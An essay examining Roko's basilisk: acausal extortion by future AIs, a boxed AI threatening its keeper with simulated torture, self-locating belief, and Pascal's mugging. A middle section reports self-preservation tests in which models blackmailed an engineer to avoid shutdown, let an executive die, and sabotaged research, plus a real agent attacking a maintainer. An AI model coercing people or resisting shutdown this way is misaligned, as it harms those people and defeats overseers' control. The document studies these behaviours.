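Versions of the basilisk already conflict in this way. Roko's donors were supposed to fund an institute that hoped to build a safe AI. In later versions the AI doesn't share human values, and some people who fear it think it would want researchers to stop working on safety. A person who obeyed the original threat would then be defying the later one. It's hard to call these a single demand just because both AIs would want to exist.

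### A motive to exist is not yet a motive to threaten

Gallow distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue, since pursuing something has drawbacks and risks of its own. Being a billionaire would help him get many of the things he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail.

An AI might value its own existence enormously without having a good reason to threaten anyone. It would see a point in punishing people for past actions only if it had a suitable decision theory, and needing to be built doesn't give it one. People who fear the basilisk answer that instrumental convergence could be defined widely enough to include acausal influence on the past. But the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Tarsney concern agents choosing among possible futures, so they don't support the wider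 definition.

Threats may also be a bad way for an AI to get itself built. Roko himself thought that nobody should create the AI he had imagined. Suppose, as before, that each helper gives the AI 100 units of value and each opponent takes away 100. If fear of the AI turns 30 people into helpers and 31 into opponents, the threat leaves it 100 units worse off, even before it spends anything on punishment. An AI that wants to be built therefore has a motive to be one that people would want to build, and most people would rather build an AI that cures diseases than one that tortures supporters who did too little to help it.

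This doesn't rule out a threat. Threats might persuade people who would never help for nicer reasons, and the reputation of AI in general may depend very little on what any one AI would do. But wanting to exist gives an AI a reason to make threats only when they work better than the alternatives. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a country seeking power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. An AI that wants to exist could also have other desires that make torture unattractive.

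### Can anyone tell which acts help?

When someone on LessWrong asked a person who feared the basilisk what it would want people to do, the answer was whatever would make it more likely to exist. That answer describes a result without specifying how to achieve it.

In the example of projects A and B, helping A raised the overall chance of a superintelligence by 1 in a billion, because A's chance rose by 5 in a billion and B's fell by 4. If B's had fallen by 6, the overall chance would have dropped by 1 in a billion. This could happen if the money allowed A to try something reckless that frightened a government into shutting down both projects. A donor therefore has to estimate B's loss quite accurately to know that her help makes a superintelligence more likely overall, and she may not even be able to tell which project a donation would hurt.

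Ordinary donors face this kind of problem too, but they usually get some feedback. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count how many children later get malaria. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a particular gift made a superintelligence more likely. One LessWrong participant thought any individual's influence was probably negligible and that people were almost certainly overlooking other crucial considerations.

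An AI could avoid the problem by sparing anyone who sincerely tried to help, whatever the outcome. But, as with guesses about an unknown demand, sincere efforts benefit the AI only if they succeed more often than they backfire.

This objection has limits, because some acts have fairly predictable effects, at least on the chance that somebody builds a powerful AI. Designing a much faster computer chip probably raises that chance. A leading researcher at an AI company has more influence than someone who sends $20 to a research institute. The demand is therefore clearer for a few people than for most, though even the chip designer doesn't know whether she is helping the AI she fears or its rival.

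### Could rival AIs agree on one demand?

The discussion so far has assumed that A and B compete, but people who take the basilisk seriously deny that they would have to. Logical decision theories were developed partly to solve problems in which agents do badly by competing, such as the prisoner's dilemma. These people argue that if superintelligences can threaten people who lived before them, they should also be able to make agreements with each other across possible futures. They could agree to punish everyone who didn't help build at least one of them.

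This argument has some merit. Suppose people can work on making computer chips cheaper, and each person who does raises both A's and B's chances of being built by 2 in a billion. Each AI can demand either help for itself or work on chips. Half of the people obey A's demand and half obey B's. The table shows how much each AI's chance rises per person, in billionths, with A's figure first.

| | B demands help for itself | B demands work on chips |
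|---|---|---|
| **A demands help for itself** | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5, −1 |
| **A demands work on chips** | −1, 3.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B demands, A does better by demanding help for itself, and the same is true of B. If both do so, they get 0.5 each, but they would get 2 each if both demanded work on chips. Psychological twins who followed a logical decision theory would both demand work on chips.

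Unlike twins, A and B have different goals and designs, and only one of them will ever exist. If that is A, it knows B only as a project that lost, and it has to work out whether B would have kept the agreement had it won. A superintelligence might be much better at this than a human, particularly if it can read the losing project's code. The link between A and B is at least easier to imagine than one between a superintelligence and a person who read about it on a forum.

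A also needs a reason to join the agreement. If nine people in ten would obey A's demand and only one in ten would obey B's, A gains 4.1 on average when both AIs demand help for themselves, but only 2 from the agreement. An AI that people are much more likely to obey has little reason to share with its rivals, and B can't offer A much.

One LessWrong user suggested that all the AIs humanity might create shared an interest in extorting us. Another replied that they didn't form a natural coalition, since some would have directly opposed values and some might care about the welfare of all beings. An AI that wanted development to go slowly would not join a demand for cheaper chips. An AI that cared about people would not agree to torture them, and it could use whatever bargaining power it had to get the other AIs to drop the threat.

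Finally, to obey an agreement among AIs, people would have to know that the AIs had settled on chips and not, for example, on training more engineers or electing a friendlier government. Superintelligences may be able to predict each other's choices, but it would take further argument to show that humans can predict the terms of their agreement.

### Would they agree to leave people alone?

If advanced minds can reach agreements without communicating, some of those agreements may protect people from extortion. Andrew Critch thinks short proofs are a better basis for such deals than simulations, but he also thinks deals between two particular agents matter much less than norms that a vast number of civilisations could work out for themselves and broadly accept. He calls this broader idea acausal normalcy. On his view, an agent that wants to get along with all of these civilisations should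 ask what they would generally agree on, much as moral philosophers ask what everyone could accept.

Critch expects many of these norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as the walls of a home, a person's skin or the borders of a country. He thinks "You should get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to be such a norm than a rule about following fashion. Similarly, an alien civilisation should get our consent before visiting Earth. He doesn't prove that these are the norms, but torturing people for failing to obey a threat they never received would clearly violate boundaries. Other LessWrong users have therefore taken acausal normalcy as a reason to think that superintelligences would reject the basilisk's policy.

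People who fear the basilisk answer that the norms might protect only minds capable of taking part in such agreements. We negotiate with each other but not with the cows we eat or the microbes we wash off our hands, and superintelligences might see us the same way. A commenter replying to Critch also worried that a being that knew it was more powerful than everybody else would have little reason to cooperate. However, even a very powerful being may be unsure that nobody stronger exists.

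That uncertainty may restrain the AI. If it excludes humans because they are too simple, it has to consider that a more advanced mind might exclude it for the same reason. Superintelligences that care about evolved creatures might also retaliate. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of existing, and a policy of torture would lose it a millionth of its resources on average through retaliation. To break even, the policy must raise the AI's chance of existing by at least one in ten million. If each extra helper adds 5 in a billion, that takes 20 of them. If they help AI in general and each adds only 0.5 in a billion, it takes 200. People who fear the basilisk think a millionth is far too high, and that unfriendly AIs might outnumber friendly ones. Nobody can measure the expected loss or the ratio of unfriendly to friendly AIs.

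Critch doesn't claim that these norms would keep us safe. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, and he points out that humans treat each other badly despite their own norms. So acausal normalcy doesn't rule out extortion by an AI, but it does make it difficult to use cooperation among AIs as an argument for the basilisk, because the same reasoning that lets rivals agree on a demand might let them agree not to make one. The commenter who worried about power also faced the original problem, asking "but which ones?" after suggesting that it might be best to help powerful beings come into existence if they tend to value their own preservation.

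### How much of the symmetry is left

Because an AI has to be built, whatever its goal, more possible AIs have a reason to punish people for not helping than an arbitrary choice of goal would suggest. An AI that opposes all AI, and so punishes people for helping, is possible but much more peculiar than one that is glad to exist. Anyone who claims that the two kinds of punishment are exactly equally likely has to explain away this difference, and I doubt that anyone could do so convincingly.

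The size of the difference is a separate question. Suppose again that refusing carries an expected harm of 1,000 and that complying requires a sacrifice equal to 10. When helping removes only a tenth of the danger, as it did with A and B, complying reduces the expected harm by 100. Suppose also that the person isn't sure whether her act makes superintelligence more or less likely, and that a mistake would increase her danger by as much as success would reduce it.

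| What she faces | Expected harm avoided | Gain after paying the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One possible AI, and she knows how to help it | 1,000 | 990 |
| Two equal rivals, and she is sure that her act helps overall | 100 | 90 |
| Two equal rivals, and she is 60% sure | 20 | 10 |
| Two equal rivals, and she is 55% sure | 10 | 0 |
| Two equal rivals, and she has no idea | 0 | −10 |

With these numbers, someone who is less than 55% sure that her act helps should refuse. A much larger punishment would lower that threshold almost to 50%. The AI's need to be built therefore doesn't rule out the argument if vast harms can outweigh tiny differences in probability.

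The AI's need to be built does not make punishment itself more likely. The figure of 1,000 is already based on the assumptions that an AI might follow through and that its targets can respond to what it would really do. An AI can be glad that people built it and still gain nothing by punishing those who didn't help. A shared demand is hard to find mostly because the AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows which AI it will be. That difficulty would not arise with a confined AI that already exists and wants a particular guard to release it.

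## What changes when the AI exists and is confined?

Suppose a powerful AI is running on a computer with no connection to the outside world. It can exchange text with a keeper, who could release it by plugging in a network cable. It tells her that it will get out eventually and will then torture her unless she was the one who let it out.

The keeper knows that this AI wants her to let it out. It could probably achieve more outside the box whether its final goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems, so wanting to get out is a situational motive, one that comes from the AI's position. An AI that would punish her for releasing this one is also possible, but she has only imagined that AI, while the one in the box exists and has told her its plans. The many-gods objection therefore still applies, but with much less force. The keeper also learns of the threat by reading the AI's message,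 so she doesn't need to model a machine that nobody has built.

### What a refusal prevents

If the keeper refuses to release the AI, it can carry out its threat to torture her only if it gets out some other way, perhaps because the keeper on the next shift gives in. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that, and a 1% chance that the AI would then punish her. Her risk of torture if she refuses is 0.2%. But if she complies, she frees an AI that was willing to threaten her with torture, and it could hurt her whatever it promised. If she thinks the chance of that is more than 0.2%, letting it out is more dangerous for her, even before she considers the danger to anybody else.

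Once free, the AI would gain little by tormenting a keeper who had refused to release it, though it might want to intimidate other people it still needed. But unlike Roko's AI, it exists before the keeper decides. Even under causal decision theory, it could therefore have a reason to rewrite itself now so that it will punish her later if she refuses.

A confined AI that had committed itself to carrying out a threat would still have to convince its keeper that it had done so. It might show her its code, but one LessWrong user asked why a keeper would check it, since she would be better off if the AI couldn't commit itself. Someone replied that the AI might have committed itself to punishing keepers who refused to look. But that threat could only influence her if she knew about it without having looked at the code, and it isn't clear how she could.

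### Models that could blackmail an engineer

Researchers have put existing AI models in a similar position. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which models worked for fictional companies and could act on their own. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI’s Shutdown Simulation Sparks Fresh Concerns Over AI Safety*, Anthropic tested Google's and OpenAI's models as well as its own, Claude. It gave them objectives and access to internal tools and emails. In one scenario, Claude had learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude threatened to send the details to everyone concerned and told him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

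This threat has a definite demand and a deadline. A keeper can protect himself by leaving the box shut, but the engineer can't protect himself just by going ahead with the wipe, because Claude could send the emails before five o'clock.

News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair in about 84% of cases in a test where it learned it would be replaced. It made the threats openly, when it had no conventional way left to protect itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports a rate of up to 96% for the same model.

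A model's situation can also lead it to do harm without threatening anyone. In another test that News Ghana describes, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 94% of the time. DeepSeek R1 reasoned that a dead executive could not shut it down. An AI that can achieve its goal by letting someone die doesn't need that person's cooperation, so it has nothing to demand from them.

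In *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical account of Anthropic's later work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the models' behaviour mainly to gaps in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think Claude treated the office scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like the AIs in the texts it had learned from, many of which were science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

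If this is right, the threats are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they seem. A model might blackmail someone because it inferred that it couldn't achieve its goal after a shutdown, or because it was continuing the story the way it predicts such stories go.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out of Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the average fell to about 3%. Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the agentic misalignment test.

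The newer models faced the same kind of shutdown and had access to the same kind of secret. So although the situation determines what a threatening AI would demand, it doesn't settle whether the AI makes a threat, which training influences very strongly.

A perfect score on one test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a method of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail scenario and another about stealing a company's files. The models clearly refused to steal the files. In the blackmail scenario, some of their answers hit the length limit partway through what looked like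 a refusal. Both scenarios were already public, and the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the original study was irresponsible. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a model to blackmail someone. He also said they had made blackmail "really the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

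If Sacks is right about the revisions, the 96% rate doesn't show how often an AI would blackmail people in an ordinary office. But his remark about logic supports the idea that an AI's situation can determine what it demands. If blackmail was the only logical choice in that scenario, anyone who knew the scenario could have predicted both the threat and the demand.

At least one case of coercion has also occurred outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library. After a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

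In simulations, Lynch and colleagues found new kinds of failure in models from several developers, including secret sabotage and help with fraud. They urge caution in estimating how often these failures occur, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to suit particular models. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The matplotlib agent harmed a maintainer after the maintainer had refused its code, but that decision could still be reversed, so the attack might still have got the code accepted. The engineer in Anthropic's test could also still cancel the wipe. Roko's AI would be punishing people for a choice that nobody could change any more, and these cases provide no evidence that an AI would do that. The blackmail rates also don't show how often Claude would have sent the emails once it was certain that the wipe would go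 ahead.

### Torture inside the box

A sealed AI can't leak anyone's secrets, but it has its own computing power. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a short story on LessWrong in which an AI uses this power to threaten its keeper, Dave, who has just refused to release it. The AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and relive everything since, and that it will torture only those who decide not to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

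This gives Dave a selfish reason to worry, even if he doesn't care what happens to copies of himself. He also can't prevent the punishment by keeping the AI confined, because the torture takes place inside the box.

If the AI has already made 999 copies of Dave, then 1,000 people remember being Dave, and only one of them is outside the box. If he is equally likely to be any of them, there is a 99.9% chance that he is a copy. With *N* copies, the chance is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 50% for one copy and 80% for four. With 3 million copies, his chance of being the original is about one in 3 million.

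Suppose Dave counts his own torture as a loss of 1,000 and the AI's escape as a loss of 10,000. If he refuses, he loses 999 on average. If he agrees, the AI escapes only if he is the original, so he seems to lose just 10 on average. But the original Dave reasons the same way and agrees too, so the AI escapes even though each of the 1,000 Daves thinks his own decision is very unlikely to free it.

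The psychological twins in the prisoner's dilemma had the same problem. On a logical decision theory, Dave should choose as if he were deciding for all 1,000 people. Agreeing then costs the full 10,000, compared with 999 for refusing, so he should refuse. (If he cares about the copies as much as himself, the torture adds up to a loss of 999,000, and agreeing looks better again.)

In Armstrong's story, the AI says that it will make the copies only if Dave refuses. One reader objected that Dave must be the original, because the AI was still waiting for his answer and so had made no copies yet. That doesn't follow, because a copy made later would remember the same wait. A better objection is that a perfect copy of a man who refused will also refuse, so no copy will ever accept the AI's offer to spare it. Anyone who releases the AI must therefore be the original, and he has really let it out.

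### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Elga defends the assumption that Dave is equally likely to be any of these people. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. He gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his own, so both of them are reading the message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

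Dr. Evil knows what is happening on the moon and in the laboratory, but not which of the two men he is. Philosophers call beliefs about who one is or what time it is self-locating beliefs. Elga argues that if two people in the same world have indistinguishable experiences, someone who knows he is one of them should think he is equally likely to be either. Dr. Evil should therefore give himself a 50% chance of being the duplicate and surrender.

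Elga's argument for equal chances uses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss the coin and make a duplicate of him. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still think that heads has a 10% chance.

That answer is correct only if he would have given himself a 50% chance of being Al had both men woken up. If he would have said 80%, the chance that the coin landed heads and he is Al is 8%, and the chance that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 18%. Once he learns that one of these is true, the chance of heads is 8 out of 26, or about 31%. If he would have said 50%, the two chances are 5% and 45%, and the chance of heads stays at 10%.

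Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, conclude from a calculation of this kind that Elga's argument is circular. Someone who already believed he was probably Al would treat waking up as evidence that the coin had landed heads. He would have no reason to accept Elga's claim about the coin unless he already thought he was equally likely to be Al or his duplicate. Azhar and colleagues still think equal chances are reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

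In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson rejects the view that Dr. Evil should assign equal probabilities to the two possibilities about who he is. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot the same probability, but nobody has grounds for assigning an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's uncertainty resembles the second case. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike without settling on 50%, for example by giving each a range from 20% to 80%.

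Weatherson also describes a paradox about a woman with infinitely many duplicates. Each duplicate has a whole number written on each leg in ink she can't see, and every combination occurs. Whatever the number on her left leg is, infinitely many numbers are larger and only finitely many are not, so if she gives each possibility an equal chance, she will be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. If she starts with the right leg instead, she will be certain that the number on her left leg is larger. Weatherson admits that this doesn't conclusively refute Elga.

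These disputes would be little comfort to Dave if he knew the copies existed. Even a 20% chance of a thousand years of torture is terrifying, whether or not anyone can justify a more exact figure. He has better grounds for doubting that the copies exist.

### Does Dave have to believe the AI?

Elga's principle applies only to people who live in the same world, so it doesn't imply that a world in which the AI has made copies is as likely as one in which it hasn't. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has made 999 copies of him, his chance of being one of them is just under 1%.

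A different rule would give a possibility more weight the more people would be in Dave's position if it were true. Under that rule, the chance that he is a copy would be about 91%. The AI could then frighten Dave as much as it liked by claiming to have made more copies, unless he became more sceptical as the number grew.

Several readers of Armstrong's story doubted that the AI could reconstruct Dave's mind using only the text they had exchanged. If it had to guess at his childhood, its copies would remember a different childhood from the real Dave's. Dave could still worry that the AI had invented his whole past. But Elga treats that as an ordinary sceptical hypothesis, like the idea that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat, and he thinks people can reasonably give such hypotheses very little credence.

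The AI's hardware is another reason to doubt that it could carry out its threat. Torturing a million copies of Dave for a thousand subjective years each would mean simulating a billion years of experience. If Dave can cut the power within ten seconds, the computer would have to run the equivalent of about 3 million billion human minds at normal speed. A more modest threat, such as torturing ten copies for a minute, would be easier to believe.

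The AI might also be bluffing. If Dave refuses, torturing his copies gains it nothing, and he can't see whether it is doing so. Armstrong asked readers to suppose that Dave knows the AI is trustworthy by design, which would rule out a bluff. But a design that guaranteed honesty and still allowed threats of torture would be strange. One reader pointed out that a trustworthy AI could instead promise to behave well after its release.

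Elga was uneasy that, on his argument, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his own, which he would torture if they surrendered. After reading the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could have created thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have responded by creating millions more.

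Dave could make a commitment too. One LessWrong user suggested that keepers commit to having a future friendly AI simulate people in their position and reward those who refused. If the boxed AI will torture 999 copies of Dave for refusing and a friendly AI will reward 9,000, Dave has about a 10% chance of torture and a 90% chance of a reward if he refuses.

The many-gods objection becomes stronger again when a threat depends on copies. The boxed AI's demand is clear because it is the only AI talking to Dave, but anyone with enough computing power could copy him and attach a different demand to the copies. He would then need to know who was likely to make them and what they wanted.

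### Could the simulation already be running?

People who fear the basilisk sometimes share Dave's worry, even though their AI isn't confined to a box. They worry that the AI may already exist and that the world they know is its simulation of people deciding whether to help it. It could then punish them at any time. Because they would be the copies themselves, they wouldn't have to care about a copy made after their death for the threat to matter to them.

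*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* presents an argument that this is more likely than it sounds. Suppose that in an ordinary world only one person in ten thousand ever wonders whether to help create simulations that punish people who refuse to help create them. In a universe full of such simulations, nearly everyone wonders about it, so the thought is about ten thousand times more likely there. Someone who gave that universe one chance in a million should therefore raise her estimate to about 1% when she finds herself wondering.

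The post acknowledges that the same reasoning would favour any universe in which most people had her thoughts. One such universe might be full of simulations that punish people for saying yes. If its probability also rises ten-thousandfold, the ratio between the two dangers stays the same, but any difference between them also grows ten-thousandfold.

In a discussion with readers, the post's author also came to doubt the ten-thousandfold increase. Another way to reason about such cases is to ask only whether this particular person exists and has this thought. On this approach, her wondering is no evidence that she is in a simulation, because there is exactly one of her on either hypothesis.

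It's also unclear why anybody would run the simulations. Simulated people can't help create an AI that is already running them. The post suggests that the simulators might fear that they are in a simulation themselves and will be punished if they don't punish others. One reader replied that a frightened simulator would try to please whoever was simulating it, which probably wouldn't involve long-dead people. It would punish them only if it thought its own simulator wanted that, and that simulator would also need a reason, perhaps fear of its own simulator.

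Someone who finds all this extremely far-fetched might start at one chance in a trillion. If she accepts the ten-thousandfold increase, her estimate rises to one in a hundred million. With the punishment and cost used in earlier examples, that is exactly the break-even point for complying.

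## How much should a tiny chance of a huge punishment count?

In the earlier examples, the chance of punishment was one in a million. Suppose a person wondering whether to help Roko's AI reaches that figure by guessing the probability of each of four claims, assuming the previous ones are true, and multiplying the results.

| Guess | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AI powerful enough to punish her | 0.5 |
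| It follows through on threats against people who refused | 0.02 |
| It can identify her, or recreate her if she has died | 0.1 |
| Its choice about her depends on how she reasons now | 0.001 |

The numbers are invented. The second and fourth are low because punishing past refusals rarely gains an AI anything, and because people can't tell a real threat from a bluff.

She also has to guess how much more likely this danger is than punishment for helping. If punishment for helping is 1% less likely and the harm is again 1,000,000,000, complying is worth 10, exactly what she gives up by doing it.

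If she doubles any one of these five guesses, complying is worth 20 and she should comply, but if she halves any one, it is worth 5 and she should refuse. She has no good way to tell whether the chance of follow-through is 2% or 4%. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on the days he gave a 20% chance of rain, but there is no record of superintelligences to check her guesses against. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, complying could be worth anything from 0.04 to 2,430.

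Rough guesses are often good enough. If a smoke alarm costs $20 and removes a one in a thousand chance of losing $200,000, it is worth $200, and it is still worth buying if that estimate is five times too high. The basilisk calculation balances exactly only because of the numbers chosen here, but nobody has good grounds for choosing numbers that would clearly favor either side.

Accounting for uncertainty can make the result more extreme. Suppose she thinks the fourth probability is equally likely to be 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1. The average is about 0.034, nearly all of it from the highest guess, and complying is now worth about 337. Uncertainty about the imbalance can instead cancel out, because the imbalance can be negative. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 1% in either direction, the average is zero and complying is worth nothing.

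Somebody who fears the basilisk can also assume a worse punishment, because whoever tells the story can make it as bad as they like. If the punishment is a thousand times worse, complying is worth 10,000 with the original guesses, and still more than 300 if all five guesses are twice as high as they should be.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who claims that our world is a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars.

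The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

A bigger threat is presumably less believable, but its expected harm is still greater unless the probability falls at least as fast as the harm grows. If a threat of ten times the harm is one-tenth as likely, the expected harm stays the same. If it is half as likely, the expected harm is five times as large.

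Yudkowsky was worried about reasoners that use Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It bases each hypothesis's starting probability on the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves that probability for every extra binary digit in the program. Twenty extra digits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a very short program can compute the enormous number 3^^^^3, so the threatened harm can grow far more than a millionfold. Yudkowsky considered a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1, and multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3.

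Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times its contents, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, which would remove this limit. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 99 days, so Pascal hands it over.

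Every number in the dialogue is finite, so objections to the infinite rewards in Pascal's wager don't apply here. Pascal admits, though, that his utility, which measures how good an outcome is for him, has no upper limit.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger, but he had no satisfactory solution. He also saw that an AI that did these calculations would ignore almost everything except tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues similarly that, with infinite values, anyone who accepts this reasoning has to keep looking for tiny asymmetries.

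Roko's AI would have to use real computers to torture people, so the punishment it could inflict has some upper limit. But that limit could be high enough for the same problem to arise.

### Fifty thousand small steps

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to simply give less weight to very unlikely outcomes. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance lowered by another 0.1%, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

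Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but making all of them looks crazy. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory gives up a certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
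- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that suffering raises the same problem. Suppose someone is certain to suffer a year of misery. A 99.9% chance of ten years would be worse, and a slightly lower chance of a hundred years would be worse still. If every step makes things worse, then after 50,000 steps, a chance of less than one in 10^21 of 10^50,000 years of misery is worse than the certain year. She should therefore accept a year of misery to avoid something that will almost certainly not happen. Anyone who disagrees must either reject transitivity or say that at some step, ten times as much misery was no worse because it was 0.1% less likely.

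### A limit on how bad things can be

One way to keep extreme threats from justifying compliance is to deny that harm can grow without limit. If complying lowers the chance of punishment by one in a hundred million, and harm is capped at 100 million units, then complying prevents at most 1 unit of expected harm. If complying also makes someone 10 units worse off, it isn't worthwhile, however extreme the AI's threat is.

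According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists think rational agents can't have unbounded utilities. One drawback of this view that the paper describes is that the value of an extra happy life then depends on how many others there are.

A stranger consequence of a limit on harm is that a tiny gain can justify risking vastly more misery. Suppose a coin toss brings an hour of happiness on tails and 10 billion years of misery on heads, and that this much misery is already very close to the limit. Then it would be worth accepting 10^80 years of misery on heads in exchange for one more second of happiness on tails. This reverses an example that Beckstead and Thomas give for happiness. They are especially sceptical about a limit on badness, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

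It's also unclear where the limit should be. With a limit of 10,000,000,000, complying could be worth as much as 100, so the threat would succeed. Choosing a lower limit just to get the answer one wants wouldn't show that the answer is right.

An AI might be able to choose what it cares about. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) includes a story in which an AI changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be enormously bad for it. But a person can't protect herself by deciding that a second century of torture wouldn't matter much.

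*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps unbounded utilities and distinguishes between infinities of different sizes. If heaven is worth some infinite amount, a 99% chance of it is worth 99 times as much as a 1% chance. This gives the right answer in Duncan's two lotteries for infinite happiness. But if the AI could torture someone forever, complying would still be worth any finite sacrifice if it made such torture even slightly less likely overall.

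### Ignoring very small chances

Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. He called this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the person in the example could ignore the basilisk without deciding how bad the punishment would be.

Ignoring every outcome below a fixed probability doesn't work, because almost any outcome can be divided into very unlikely ones. A house with a 1% chance of catching fire this year has about a one in 50 million chance of catching fire in any particular minute. If the owner treats a fire in each minute as a separate outcome, she will ignore them all and have no reason to insure the house.

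Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme at each end, except to break ties. The fire now counts, because there is a 1% chance of an outcome at least that bad. But the threshold still matters far too much, because a thousand years of torture with a probability just below it would count for less than a pinprick with a probability just above it.

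Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise way of applying the idea either leads back to the verdicts it was supposed to prevent or makes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with context doesn't solve the problem.

Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores a possibility also ignores how likely and how bad it is, so she treats a small risk the same as a much smaller one. Yet people reasonably wear seat belts on short drives, where the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million.

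Monton's defence is that people live only once, and not for very long. Someone who drives every day takes the same small risk thousands of times, so wearing a seat belt is sensible. But if complying with the basilisk prevents punishment once in a hundred million cases, a person would need to face an enormous number of similar threats before she could expect complying to help her even once.

### Doubting claims of enormous influence

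The economist Robin Hanson made a different suggestion in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. The more people whose fate a mugger claims to control, the more sceptical we should be that some random person has that power. This is called a leverage penalty. If one person decides the fate of a million others, only about one person in a million can have that power. Multiplying the number of people at risk by a thousand makes the claim about a thousand times less likely, so the expected harm stays about the same.

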